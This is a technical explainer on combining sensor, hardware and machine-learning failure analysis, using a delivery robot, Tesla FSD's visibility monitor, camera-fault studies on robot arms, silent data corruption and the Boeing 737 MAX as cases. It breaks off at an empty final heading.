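Step 4 concentrates on undetected failures because the robot can react to the ones it detects. If the camera cable comes loose, no pictures arrive and the robot can stop. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) recommends a health monitor that checks for blank images from an underwater vehicle's camera. On the robot, such a monitor would detect the loose cable but not a dirty lens, because a blurred picture isn't blank.

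The person responsible for an interface doesn't have to make repairs personally. But if nobody is responsible, the camera team can report blurred pictures as a detector problem, and the detector team can send the report back as a camera problem.

### Interfaces that drawings leave out

Two components can affect each other without exchanging any data. The robot's camera and range sensor have no connection on the drawing, but they collect the same dust. They also share a battery. If it is nearly empty, the motors may lower the voltage enough during acceleration to restart both sensors at once. The fan can also affect the detector, which skips pictures when the computer overheats.

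Drawings rarely show timing either. Hawkins and colleagues note that every sensor has a lag, that some deliver readings only at intervals, and that readings can drift as a sensor ages. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds behind the wheel sensors' clock. The software then misplaces people by 30 centimetres, although the detector and the wheel sensors work correctly. Qi and colleagues list mismatches between hardware and learned components among the causes of wrong position estimates, and recommend a common time for data and results.

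Calibration links a detector to the geometry of the machine that carries it. Suppose a camera sits half a metre above the floor, and the software uses the position of people's feet in the picture to work out how far away they are. If a knock tilts the camera down by two degrees, someone 3 metres away seems to be 3.8 metres away, even though the detector still finds them and the pictures are still sharp. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. It reports that wrong values often came from errors in configuration, calibration or thresholds.

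A software update can change one side of an interface but not the other. The robot's braking software might act only on detections with a confidence above 0.5. If a new version of the detector is more accurate but generally less confident, and the threshold stays the same, the software may ignore people the robot used to brake for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents inside AI companies, where safeguards can remain calibrated to the old model after a new one replaces it. The paper derives this possibility from public documents, not from observing it in operation.

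Permissions matter because they let people change conditions that the testers assumed were fixed. Suppose the building manager is allowed to raise the robot's speed from 1 to 1.5 metres per second. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot now needs 2.25 metres to stop instead of 1. If it fails to detect someone at the usual 3 metres, it has half a second left to do so before it is too late to brake, down from 2 seconds at the old speed.

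Training data can create a point where the two analyses meet before the robot exists. Labelling pictures by hand is expensive, so the detector team might use a range sensor to label people in the training pictures automatically. People whose dark clothing reflects too little of the sensor's light get no label, and the detector learns to treat them as background. The emergency stop relies on the same type of sensor, so it can't detect them either. If the team labels its test pictures in the same way, the tests will count the detector's misses as correct.

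### HAZOP and its guidewords

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives a team a systematic way to think of what could go wrong at each interface. The method originated in the chemical industry in the 1960s. The team goes through a drawing of the system one element at a time, picks a property such as the amount or timing of what flows there, and combines it with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "late". For each combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and protective measures.

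Hawkins and colleagues suggest using HAZOP for early designs, before the team has chosen specific components, and reinterpret its guidewords for perception. "Less" means that the system detects fewer objects than are present, and "other than" means that it mistakes an object for something else. They also suggest adding "Intermittent", for detection or classification that comes and goes, and "Erroneous but Credible", for wrong but believable information.

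Both are useful where a learned component feeds hand-written software. Suppose that, to prevent false alarms, the robot brakes only after the detector has found a person in three pictures in a row. If the detector keeps finding the person in two pictures and missing the third, the robot never brakes, although the detector is right two thirds of the time. "Erroneous but Credible" directs the team to errors that pass plausibility checks. For example, hand-written software can reject a distance of minus 2 metres, but a plausibility check will accept a false report that the corridor is empty.

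For the mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems with the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and value. Timing problems stood out wherever the radiographer, the patient and the robot had to coordinate. The original requirements required the robot to respond to a command within a second. A prompt response could have been dangerous if the patient was not ready, so after the analysis the requirements allowed the robot to carry out a command only once the patient was ready and in a valid posture. The one-second limit applied from that point.

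A HAZOP of the whole system may show that a detector can give a wrong answer, but not why. Qi and colleagues' method, HILLS, therefore uses a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. The system level covers hardware, software and learned components. The lifecycle level covers how the model is developed, including data collection and labelling, and the innermost level covers the layers of the neural network. New guidewords include "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

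Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guidewords. If the vehicle takes "no action" at one level and there is "no localisation" at another, the analysts consider whether one causes the other. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only in the ideal case where analysts have chosen identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative and they leave its practical use as an open challenge. This gap is serious because joint analysis depends on tracing a hardware fault at the system level to an error inside the model.

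HAZOP also normally considers one deviation at a time, so a team can list both a blurred picture and a blocked range sensor without asking what happens if they happen together.

### Fault trees that include model errors

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes an unwanted event at the top and asks what could directly cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own. The analyst continues downwards to basic events, such as a broken relay, and uses their probabilities to calculate the probability of the top event.

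A basic event in a fault tree can also be a model error. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built such a tree for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They began with a HAZOP of the data flows. A misclassification could cause object detection to pass a wrong value to path planning, which could lead to a collision or an unsafe distance from a cable.

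A HAZOP table doesn't translate directly into a tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out each path as a chain of events and joined the chains with gates. In the tree for losing a safe distance, misclassification is a basic event. Hardware failures, such as a propeller failure, can be basic events in the same tree, so the method can combine both kinds of cause.

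In the robot's fault tree, an AND gate below the collision combines a missed person with a failed emergency stop, and dirt can cause either. If the camera team enters the dirt as "lens contamination" and the range-sensor team enters it as "blocked sensor", the calculation treats these as independent events and gives about 0.000003 collisions per encounter. If both branches refer to the same event, the result is 0.0001.

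Dong and colleagues also work backwards through the tree to find how reliable each component must be to keep the top event tolerably rare. Suppose the robot may have at most one collision in 100,000 encounters. Making the detector perfect for clean lenses would hardly reduce the present rate of one in 10,000, because dirt causes nearly all the collisions. Moving the range sensor away from the camera, so that the same dirt no longer covers both, would meet the target.

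Errors that build up over time are harder to represent in an ordinary fault tree. If the robot takes ten pictures a second and has 2 seconds to find a person, it can miss the person in several pictures and still stop in time. About 20 misses in a row would use up the 2 seconds. With worn brakes, the robot needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, which leaves only 1 second to find the person, so about 10 misses in a row would use up the time. The detector team therefore can't say how many misses in a row are dangerous without knowing the state of the brakes.

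The team also can't calculate the probability of such a run from the error rate for single pictures. Dong and colleagues measure a classifier by its probability of misclassifying a random input and assume that successive inputs are independent, but pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If the detector missed a person in half of the pictures taken through a dirty lens, and the misses were independent, 20 in a row would occur about once in a million encounters. But the robot's detector misses one person in five with the same lens, because a smudge that hides somebody in one picture will probably hide them in the next. The whole run of misses is a better basic event, with its probability estimated from complete encounters.

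### STPA and its adaptation to AI

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, puts Leveson's view of safety as a property of the whole system into practice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
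3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that, for every command, the analyst considers what happens if the controller omits it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or maintains it for too long or too short a time. The robot's braking software might fail to brake for a person, brake hard when somebody is walking close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes while the person is still in the way.

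The fourth step brings learned and conventional causes together. The software fails to brake because its process model, its internal representation of the surroundings, shows an empty corridor. The analyst then looks for everything that could make the model wrong. The detector may have missed the person, the camera software may have sent an old image, or dirt may have blurred the view. The analyst considers all these causes at this point, regardless of which team normally deals with them or whether any component has departed from its specification.

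Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a reinforcement-learning system, a text-to-image generator and a linear regression model for a hospital warning system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. They found that the method needed only a few adaptations for AI, which they published as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They argue against analysing components in isolation because problems that different people each consider minor can add up to serious harm. They also point out that checking a dataset and a model separately doesn't show the effect of combining them.

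STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and its results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources and to find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which let others inspect the analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for them. An analyst who leaves the robot's lens-cleaning schedule off the diagram, for example, may never ask what happens when a cleaner skips a day.

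### Comparing the methods

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes fault trees as especially effective for hardware-dominated systems, and STPA as a good fit for complex interactions and software. This is a reasonable guide to each method's strengths, but recent applications to systems with learned components provide little direct evidence about which method finds more hazards.

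Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to the same AI deployment. They used STPA to identify interventions that could come too late, and STECA, a related method for early design documents, to find tasks that those documents assigned to nobody. FRAM, which examines how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine, suggested ways that safeguards could gradually lose their calibration. Using only one method would have revealed a narrower range of problems.

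They had already ruled out HAZOP, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis on methodological grounds, without trying them on the same case. One of their reasons was that fault trees trace accidents to the failures of individual parts and miss interactions. The robot's tree shows that this objection is too strong, since a fault tree can include an interaction once somebody has identified it, though it is much less help in identifying it.

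Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA on the mammography robot. SHARD covered technical and procedural problems, while STPA found errors such as approving a patient's posture before it was stable. But they had limited STPA to the actions of radiographers and patients to avoid repeating the SHARD results, so the findings differ partly because of how they divided the work.

For joint analysis, it makes sense to use HAZOP or STPA to find the interactions and a fault tree to estimate how much they matter. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain, which helps when camera and machine-learning engineers have to work through the same table.

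### From a dirty lens to a collision

A completed row for the robot combines the interface map with the guidewords and the unsafe command from STPA.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interface | Pictures passing from the camera to the detector |
| Detector team's assumption | Pictures are as sharp as those used in testing |
| Camera team's assumption | The detector still finds people in a slightly blurred picture |
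| Unnoticed failure | Dirt blurs the pictures, but the camera passes its self-test |
| Guideword | Erroneous but Credible |
| Model error | The detector reports nobody ahead for the whole approach |
| Unsafe command | The braking software does not brake |
| Remaining safeguard | The emergency stop, but the same dirt may cover its range sensor |
| Hazard | The robot drives into the person |
| Person responsible | The engineer in charge of both sensors and the detector |

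Working alone, the camera team would trace the effect of the dirt only as far as the blurred picture. It would note a loss of quality, assume that the detector still finds the person, and give the fault a low priority. The detector team would work backwards from the missed person. It would examine poses, clothing and lighting but stop at the incoming picture, because it assumes a clean lens in its tests. Both analyses would end at the interface between the camera and the detector, so neither would connect the dirt to the missed person.

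The engineers of the emergency stop rely on the detector in turn, and would probably list a blocked range sensor as a separate fault. An analyst would have to trace the dirt to both sensors to see that the detector and the emergency stop that safeguards it can fail in the same encounter.

### The cost of examining combinations

The main objection to joint analysis is the amount of work. A system with 100 faults and 50 model errors has 5,000 pairs to examine. At half an hour each, one person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

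The methods themselves also take time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and says that it needs experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes producing and maintaining the records as a burden even for a system with five components, although it also reports that STPA's developers consider the method faster than older ones. The effort can be worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is little guide to the effort needed for a robot.

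Language models can help identify causes. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose causes for each unsafe command and a second model sort them into groups, but they warn that this can skew which causes analysts consider and doesn't guarantee a complete list.

Most of the saving has to come from examining fewer pairs. A fault and a model error need joint analysis only if the fault can affect the learned component, the parts that use its output, or a safeguard against the error. Suppose the robot's engineers find 12 interfaces, each with about five relevant faults and four relevant model errors. That leaves at most 240 pairs. If a quarter of those could end in a collision, filtering by severity leaves 60, which would take 30 hours to analyse.

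Filtering by severity can remove the wrong pairs if the team rates each fault separately. Stefanakos and colleagues rated deviations as high, medium, low or an annoyance. On such a scale, the camera team might rate a dirty lens as low because the robot still brakes if the detector works. A filter that keeps only high ratings would then discard the fault behind nearly all the robot's collisions. The team should therefore rate the outcome of each pair, assuming that both the fault and the model error have occurred.

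Filtering by interface can miss combinations that the map leaves out. If the map shows only data connections, it has no link between dirt on the lens and the range sensor, so the team discards that combination without examining it. Filtering pairs can also hide combinations of three or more factors. For example, worn brakes and a late detection may leave just enough room to stop on a dry floor, but not on a wet one.

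Shortcuts within a method carry similar risks. Stefanakos and colleagues dropped "early" and "late" for purely logical decisions, reasoning that a delayed decision shows up as a wrong or missing one. This saves time, but a robot that receives a correct report about an old picture has a timing problem, and the team now has to find it under "value". Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip the innermost level of HILLS if measures at the other levels deal with all the hazards found. Analysts who overestimate one of those measures, such as the check for blank images, could then end the analysis too soon.

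Engineers can partly check the interface filter by examining a random sample of the pairs it discarded. If the robot's engineers examine 50 of the 4,760 discarded pairs and find no hazard, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of them are hazardous. That could still be up to 280 pairs, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the filter works. Finding a single hazardous pair is more informative, because the engineers can trace it to the interface missing from their map and then restore every other pair that depends on that interface.

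## Sensor and hardware faults that reach a learned model

The robot's dirty lens is dangerous because the camera passes its self-test while the detector reports an empty corridor. Cars and industrial robots with learned components have the same weakness, and the computers that run those components have a milder form of it.

Ordinary checks on sensor data mostly test its format and transmission. Software can confirm that each picture has the right number of pixels, arrives on time and has no transmission errors. A picture blurred by a dirty lens passes all these checks, but a detector trained on sharp pictures may misread it.

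The detector's confidence may not reveal the problem either. Suppose it computes a score s and converts it into the probability that somebody is present, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Most places in the training pictures contain nobody, so the detector has learned to start from a score of −4. A clearly visible person adds 8, which gives a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. If blur removes all the evidence of the person, the score stays at −4 and the probability is 0.02, the same as for an empty corridor. The detector is then 98 per cent confident that nobody is there. If blur removes only half the evidence, the probability is 0.5, and the braking software can treat the report as doubtful.

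### How sensors fail

Sensor faults differ in how much they disturb the form of the data, and therefore in how easily a simple check can find them.

| Fault | What the model receives | A check that can find it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No pictures, or blank ones | Count pictures and measure brightness | Easy |
| Freezing | The same picture again and again | Compare successive pictures | Easy, if somebody thought of it |
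| Delay | Correct pictures that are too old | Compare the time of capture with a shared clock | Easy with a shared clock, hard without |
| Partial obstruction | A normal picture with a hidden or blurred patch | Look for a patch that stays the same while the robot moves | Moderate |
| Bias | Readings that are all wrong by the same amount | Compare with a second sensor or a known object | Moderate |
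| Miscalibration | Sharp pictures from a slightly wrong position or angle | Compare fixed features, such as the line of the floor, with their expected place | Hard from one picture |
| Drift | Readings whose error grows slowly | Compare with records from months ago | Hard at any one moment |

A frozen camera that keeps sending the same image can pass a check that only counts incoming images. Comparing the images works better, because electronic noise makes any two genuine images slightly different.

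Comparing each day's sensor readings with the previous day's can miss slow drift. If the robot's range sensor loses 1 millimetre of accuracy a day, this comparison is unlikely to reveal the error, but after six months the emergency stop acts on distances that are 18 centimetres wrong.

A small obstruction can matter as much as a large one. A person 3 metres from a wide-angle camera may fill only about 3 per cent of the picture. A smudge of that size can hide them completely while hardly changing the picture's average brightness.

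### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A current example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and the number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this kind of analysis typically precedes a recall.

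NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the fatal crash, on an Arizona highway in November 2023, a Model Y using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman in strong sun glare. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Her family and Tesla have settled on undisclosed terms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) reported in June.

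Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road and other traffic. When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system. The system should detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance and warn the driver early enough to take over.

NHTSA's allegation concerns the monitor more than the cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave an alert only immediately before impact. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 30 metres in a second, so a warning that late is of little use. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

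The driving model and its monitor therefore failed in the same encounters. These cases can't show how often that happens, because the sample consists of crashes. When the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over, there was usually no crash to report.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA closed the first phase of the investigation, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

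The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It asks how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

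Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver, who is the last safeguard. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks about public statements such as Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which gives a driver who believes it less reason to watch for fog.

By early December 2026, no recall, closure or published reply from Tesla had followed. The allegation is therefore still unproven, although the sequence of events in the crashes is fairly clear.

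### Responsibility for glare and for the monitor

In ISO's terms, glare that exceeds what a fault-free camera can handle exposes a functional insufficiency. NHTSA instead applies the legal term "defect" to the monitor's failure to detect the condition and warn the driver.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". Wipers may clear rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may cope with light shining into the camera. If a wiper blade wears out, ordinary rain can start to count as reduced visibility. The worn blade then exposes a limit of the driving model that never mattered before, even though the model hasn't changed.

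The monitor is just as hard to assign to a team. NHTSA asks for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets behind two versions of it, which implies that the monitor is itself a learned component. Yet it does a job that car makers traditionally give to hardware diagnostics. The camera team and the machine-learning team could each reasonably regard it as the other's responsibility.

The team responsible for the driving model should probably own the monitor, because "degraded" only has meaning relative to that model. Fog that makes one version fail may be harmless to the next. Any change to the cameras or the model can therefore make the monitor's alert threshold wrong, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the threshold when it introduced photon counting. But this team also has to deal with complaints about false alarms, so someone else should test how many degraded conditions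 the monitor misses.

### Driving models with missing or dirty cameras

Experiments, unlike crash reports, can show how the same model performs with and without a fault. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested a driving planner on recorded scenes by comparing its planned path with the one the human driver had taken.

| Camera input | Average distance from the driver's path | Collision rate of the planned paths |
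|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 metres | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 metres | 0.22% |
| Blank images | 2.76 metres | 1.83% |

With only the front camera, the average error grew by 15 per cent, but the collision rate more than doubled. A team that judged the loss of the other cameras by average error would probably call it minor. With blank images, the planner still produced paths, but they led to collisions about twenty times as often as with all cameras. The scenes were recordings, so the planner's choices didn't affect what the cameras filmed next, and the test doesn't show whether a moving car would recover from a bad plan or make it worse.

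Dirt on a camera can also greatly reduce a driving model's performance. *PriorEye* (2026) tested driving models on pictures overlaid with transparent images of real camera contamination. Severe mud on the front camera cut one model's driving score by 53.2 per cent. A version of that model that also received stored visual information about the location lost 32.5 per cent. The stored information helps because mud on the lens doesn't affect it, but it can't show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

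### Black and frozen pictures in robot arms

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two camera faults on robot arms that use vision-language-action models, which are learned models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction directly into movements. Each arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. They made one camera deliver either black pictures or the same old picture repeatedly, while the other kept working.

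Both models tested, π0.5 and GR00T, usually succeeded with normal camera images. When the scene camera's image was black, success fell to 28.9 per cent for π0.5 and 51.6 per cent for GR00T. When the image froze, success was below 10 per cent for both. Faults in the wrist camera were worse still.

Success rates hide much of the difference between the two faults. The following results are for π0.5 on one group of tasks, with the wrist camera failing from the start:

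| Wrist camera | Task success | Trials in which the arm moved other objects | Trials with sustained high force | Trials in which a joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The arm tended to move less when the camera image was black, which is unlike anything the camera normally delivers. A frozen image looks normal but is out of date, and the model kept issuing commands for the moment it showed while the arm's position changed.

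During the first second after the wrist camera's picture froze, the movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as they did with a working camera. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the two sets of commands were almost unrelated. A monitor that checks only for strange commands would therefore give no warning during the first second, while comparing successive pictures would reveal the fault almost at once.

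Although freezing was worse in some other respects, black pictures caused more dropped objects than frozen ones when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, 4.0 per cent against 2.0 for π0.5. Without information about the arm's own position, the drop rate under black pictures rose to 28.7 per cent. A camera team can't rank these two faults by severity without knowing what the arm is holding and which other data the model receives.

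Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per condition on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded ten times with normal pictures, nine times when the scene camera's picture was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black picture, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. Ten trials per condition is a small sample. Freezing the picture drove joints towards their limits in simulation, but didn't do so consistently on the real arm.

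A larger study, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), tested six robot models in about 196,000 simulated trials and found a similar weakness. All six succeeded in more than 92 per cent of normal trials. When one camera delivered frozen, delayed or replayed images, their average success rate was between 17 and 35 per cent.

The study delayed the scene camera on a real robot arm by one planning cycle. One model's success at picking up and placing an object fell from 100 to 20 per cent, but it still succeeded every time at pushing a box. An interface document that states a single permitted delay for the camera would therefore have to use the figure for the task that tolerates the least delay.

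*LIBERO-VPro* also masked the object that the arm had to pick up. Most models still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, probably because they had learned where such objects usually are. When a different object occupied the usual place and all the pictures were accurate, even the best model succeeded in only 22 per cent of trials. A camera fault that hides the object may therefore go unnoticed until somebody moves the object. A joint analysis would examine both changes together, but the study didn't test that case.

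### Training for sensor failure

One remedy is to include sensor faults in the training data. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera image blacked out in 20 per cent of the training examples. With a black scene camera, the success rate rose from 22.0 to 94.7 per cent. With a frozen scene camera, a fault absent from the training data, it rose from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent. With a frozen wrist camera, it reached only 30 per cent.

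Task success and physical safety didn't always improve together. For a model without information about the arm's position, training with a black wrist-camera image made excessive joint speeds rarer when that camera froze, but the share of time the arm spent touching the wrong things rose from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

The same team tried a remedy that needs no retraining, replacing the failed camera's contribution inside the model with an average taken from normal pictures. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised the success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which the arm disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. Because the repair replaced an obvious loss with well-formed data, the model may have treated the average as a valid observation and moved more freely.

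Training can also prepare a model for a camera in an unexpected position, which resembles miscalibration. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained conventionally on several camera views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task with a headphone stand when the camera was in a new position. Training that encourages the same action from every view raised this to 14. With that training, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which requires less precise alignment.

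Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, addressed partial sensor faults in a simulated car with a camera and a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. A drop of water on the lens spoils only a small part of the picture, so ignoring the camera entirely would waste the rest. During training, they simulated eight camera faults and five LiDAR faults and recorded which parts of the data they had damaged. The model learned from this record to estimate how reliable each part is and to give damaged parts less weight. It drove better than the models they compared it with when either or both sensors were degraded. But they warn that the simulated faults don't fully represent real ones.

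A machine-learning team can simulate only the faults it has thought of, and camera engineers know best how cameras fail. The team needs the engineers' list of faults before it can prepare the training data, so training a model to handle sensor failure already requires some joint analysis.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

An input-quality monitor is meant to detect data that the learned component can't handle, whatever the cause. Some monitors measure properties of the picture, such as sharpness, while others compare it with the training data or use the model's own estimate of uncertainty. Tao and colleagues' model outputs an uncertainty for its planned path, which rises when the sensors are badly degraded. A safety controller could use this to slow the car. Suh and colleagues mention ActFovea, a system that checks whether the pictures, the robot's state and its actions are consistent with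 each other. This suits frozen pictures, which look normal individually but don't match a moving arm.

The main difficulty is that when a fault is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers add a monitor that detects 95 per cent of dirty lenses and wrongly reports dirt in 1 per cent of encounters with a clean lens. Whenever it reports dirt, the robot stops and waits for a cleaner. If the fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, ten of them with a dirty lens, the monitor will stop robots in nine or ten of those and in about 100 encounters with a clean lens, so fewer than one alarm in ten is genuine.

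Even so, collisions would fall from one a day to about one in 17 days, if the lenses the monitor overlooks are no more dangerous than the others. If it mainly overlooks the smudges that hide people, because a smooth smudge looks like a bare wall, there could be a collision every four days. A test that reports only the 95 per cent can't distinguish these cases. As with the emergency stop, the collision rate depends on how often the monitor works in encounters where the detector has missed somebody.

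A hundred needless stops a day also put pressure on the engineers to make the monitor less sensitive. If they raise its threshold until it detects only half of the dirty lenses, the fleet will have a collision about every two days. Tesla may have faced a similar choice. NHTSA asks what the company did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and whether those changes made its system miss more real cases.

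Needless braking can be dangerous too, but the regulator has treated it as less urgent. On the day it sent Tesla these questions, it closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That inquiry didn't concern visibility alerts, so it doesn't directly show where to set the threshold for them.

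### Errors inside the computer

A fault can also reach a learned model through the computer that runs it. In a bit flip, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. *PHOENIX* (2026) lists cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltage among the causes. The flip may have no effect, crash the program, or cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result produced without any error message.

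Many computers protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which can repair some flipped bits. These codes don't help if a defective processor multiplies two numbers wrongly and then stores the wrong product correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components and manufacturing defects among the causes of such errors. These faults can come and go, which makes them hard to find.

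The way computers store numbers explains why many flips are harmless. A common format for neural networks, bfloat16, uses 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. For a stored value of 0.5, a single flip has the following effects:

| Bit that flips | Result |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven fraction bits | Between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
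| Any of the seven lower exponent bits | Between almost 0 and 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Only one of the sixteen possible flips produces an extremely large number. The others change one value among millions or billions, and the effect usually disappears when the network adds up many products. The network's final answer also often depends only on which score is highest or whether a score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the robot's detector gives a person a probability of 0.93, a small change makes no difference, but it might if the probability is 0.51. Small changes are therefore most likely to do harm when the model is already close to an error, for instance because the lens is dirty.

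How often bit flips change a model's answer depends on the model, the number format and the location of the fault. Studies also measure different effects. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that some count any loss of accuracy, while others count only correct answers that the fault made wrong. It adds that earlier measures don't show which inputs are affected. An average over easy inputs could therefore understate the danger for difficult ones.

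*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor for more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting bit errors, and the errors followed patterns instead of occurring independently. Calculations like the one for 0.5 explain why much corruption is harmless, but they can't give a failure rate for a real chip. To find that rate, engineers inject faults into the system they intend to use.

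An error's duration matters as much as its size. If an error spoils a single picture, the robot loses 0.1 of the 2 seconds it has to find a person. An error in the detector's stored weights affects every picture until the robot reloads the weights.

In systems that serve language models, one error can also affect many users. The server often stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it for every request that starts the same way. A bit flip in that shared memory can cause errors in all those requests, as can a bug in the serving software.

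Corruption from a hardware fault during training can remain in a model after the defective processor has been replaced. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected errors into the training of small language models and found that some faded as training continued, while others biased later updates and left lasting damage. The errors with the largest immediate effect weren't necessarily the most harmful. A hardware team that examines the finished product will find no fault, because the fault was in a processor used for training.

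### The Boeing 737 MAX

Faulty sensors caused automation to act wrongly before it had learned components. On the Boeing 737 MAX, conventional software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. It read this angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the first aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, a bias that left the data well formed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted MCAS command, but the same false reading also set off several other warnings that divided their attention. The revised software compares the two sensors and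 does nothing if they disagree too much.

Dependence on one sensor, checks that test only the form of its data, and reliance on a human who gets too little help are therefore old problems. Learning makes the response to a bad reading harder to predict. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so an engineer could have worked out from the design how it would respond to a reading 21 degrees too high. But it took a test to discover that π0.5 moves other objects eight times as often with a frozen picture as with a black one, because nobody could have worked this out from its design. The result may also change when the developers retrain the model.

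### The conditions that failed

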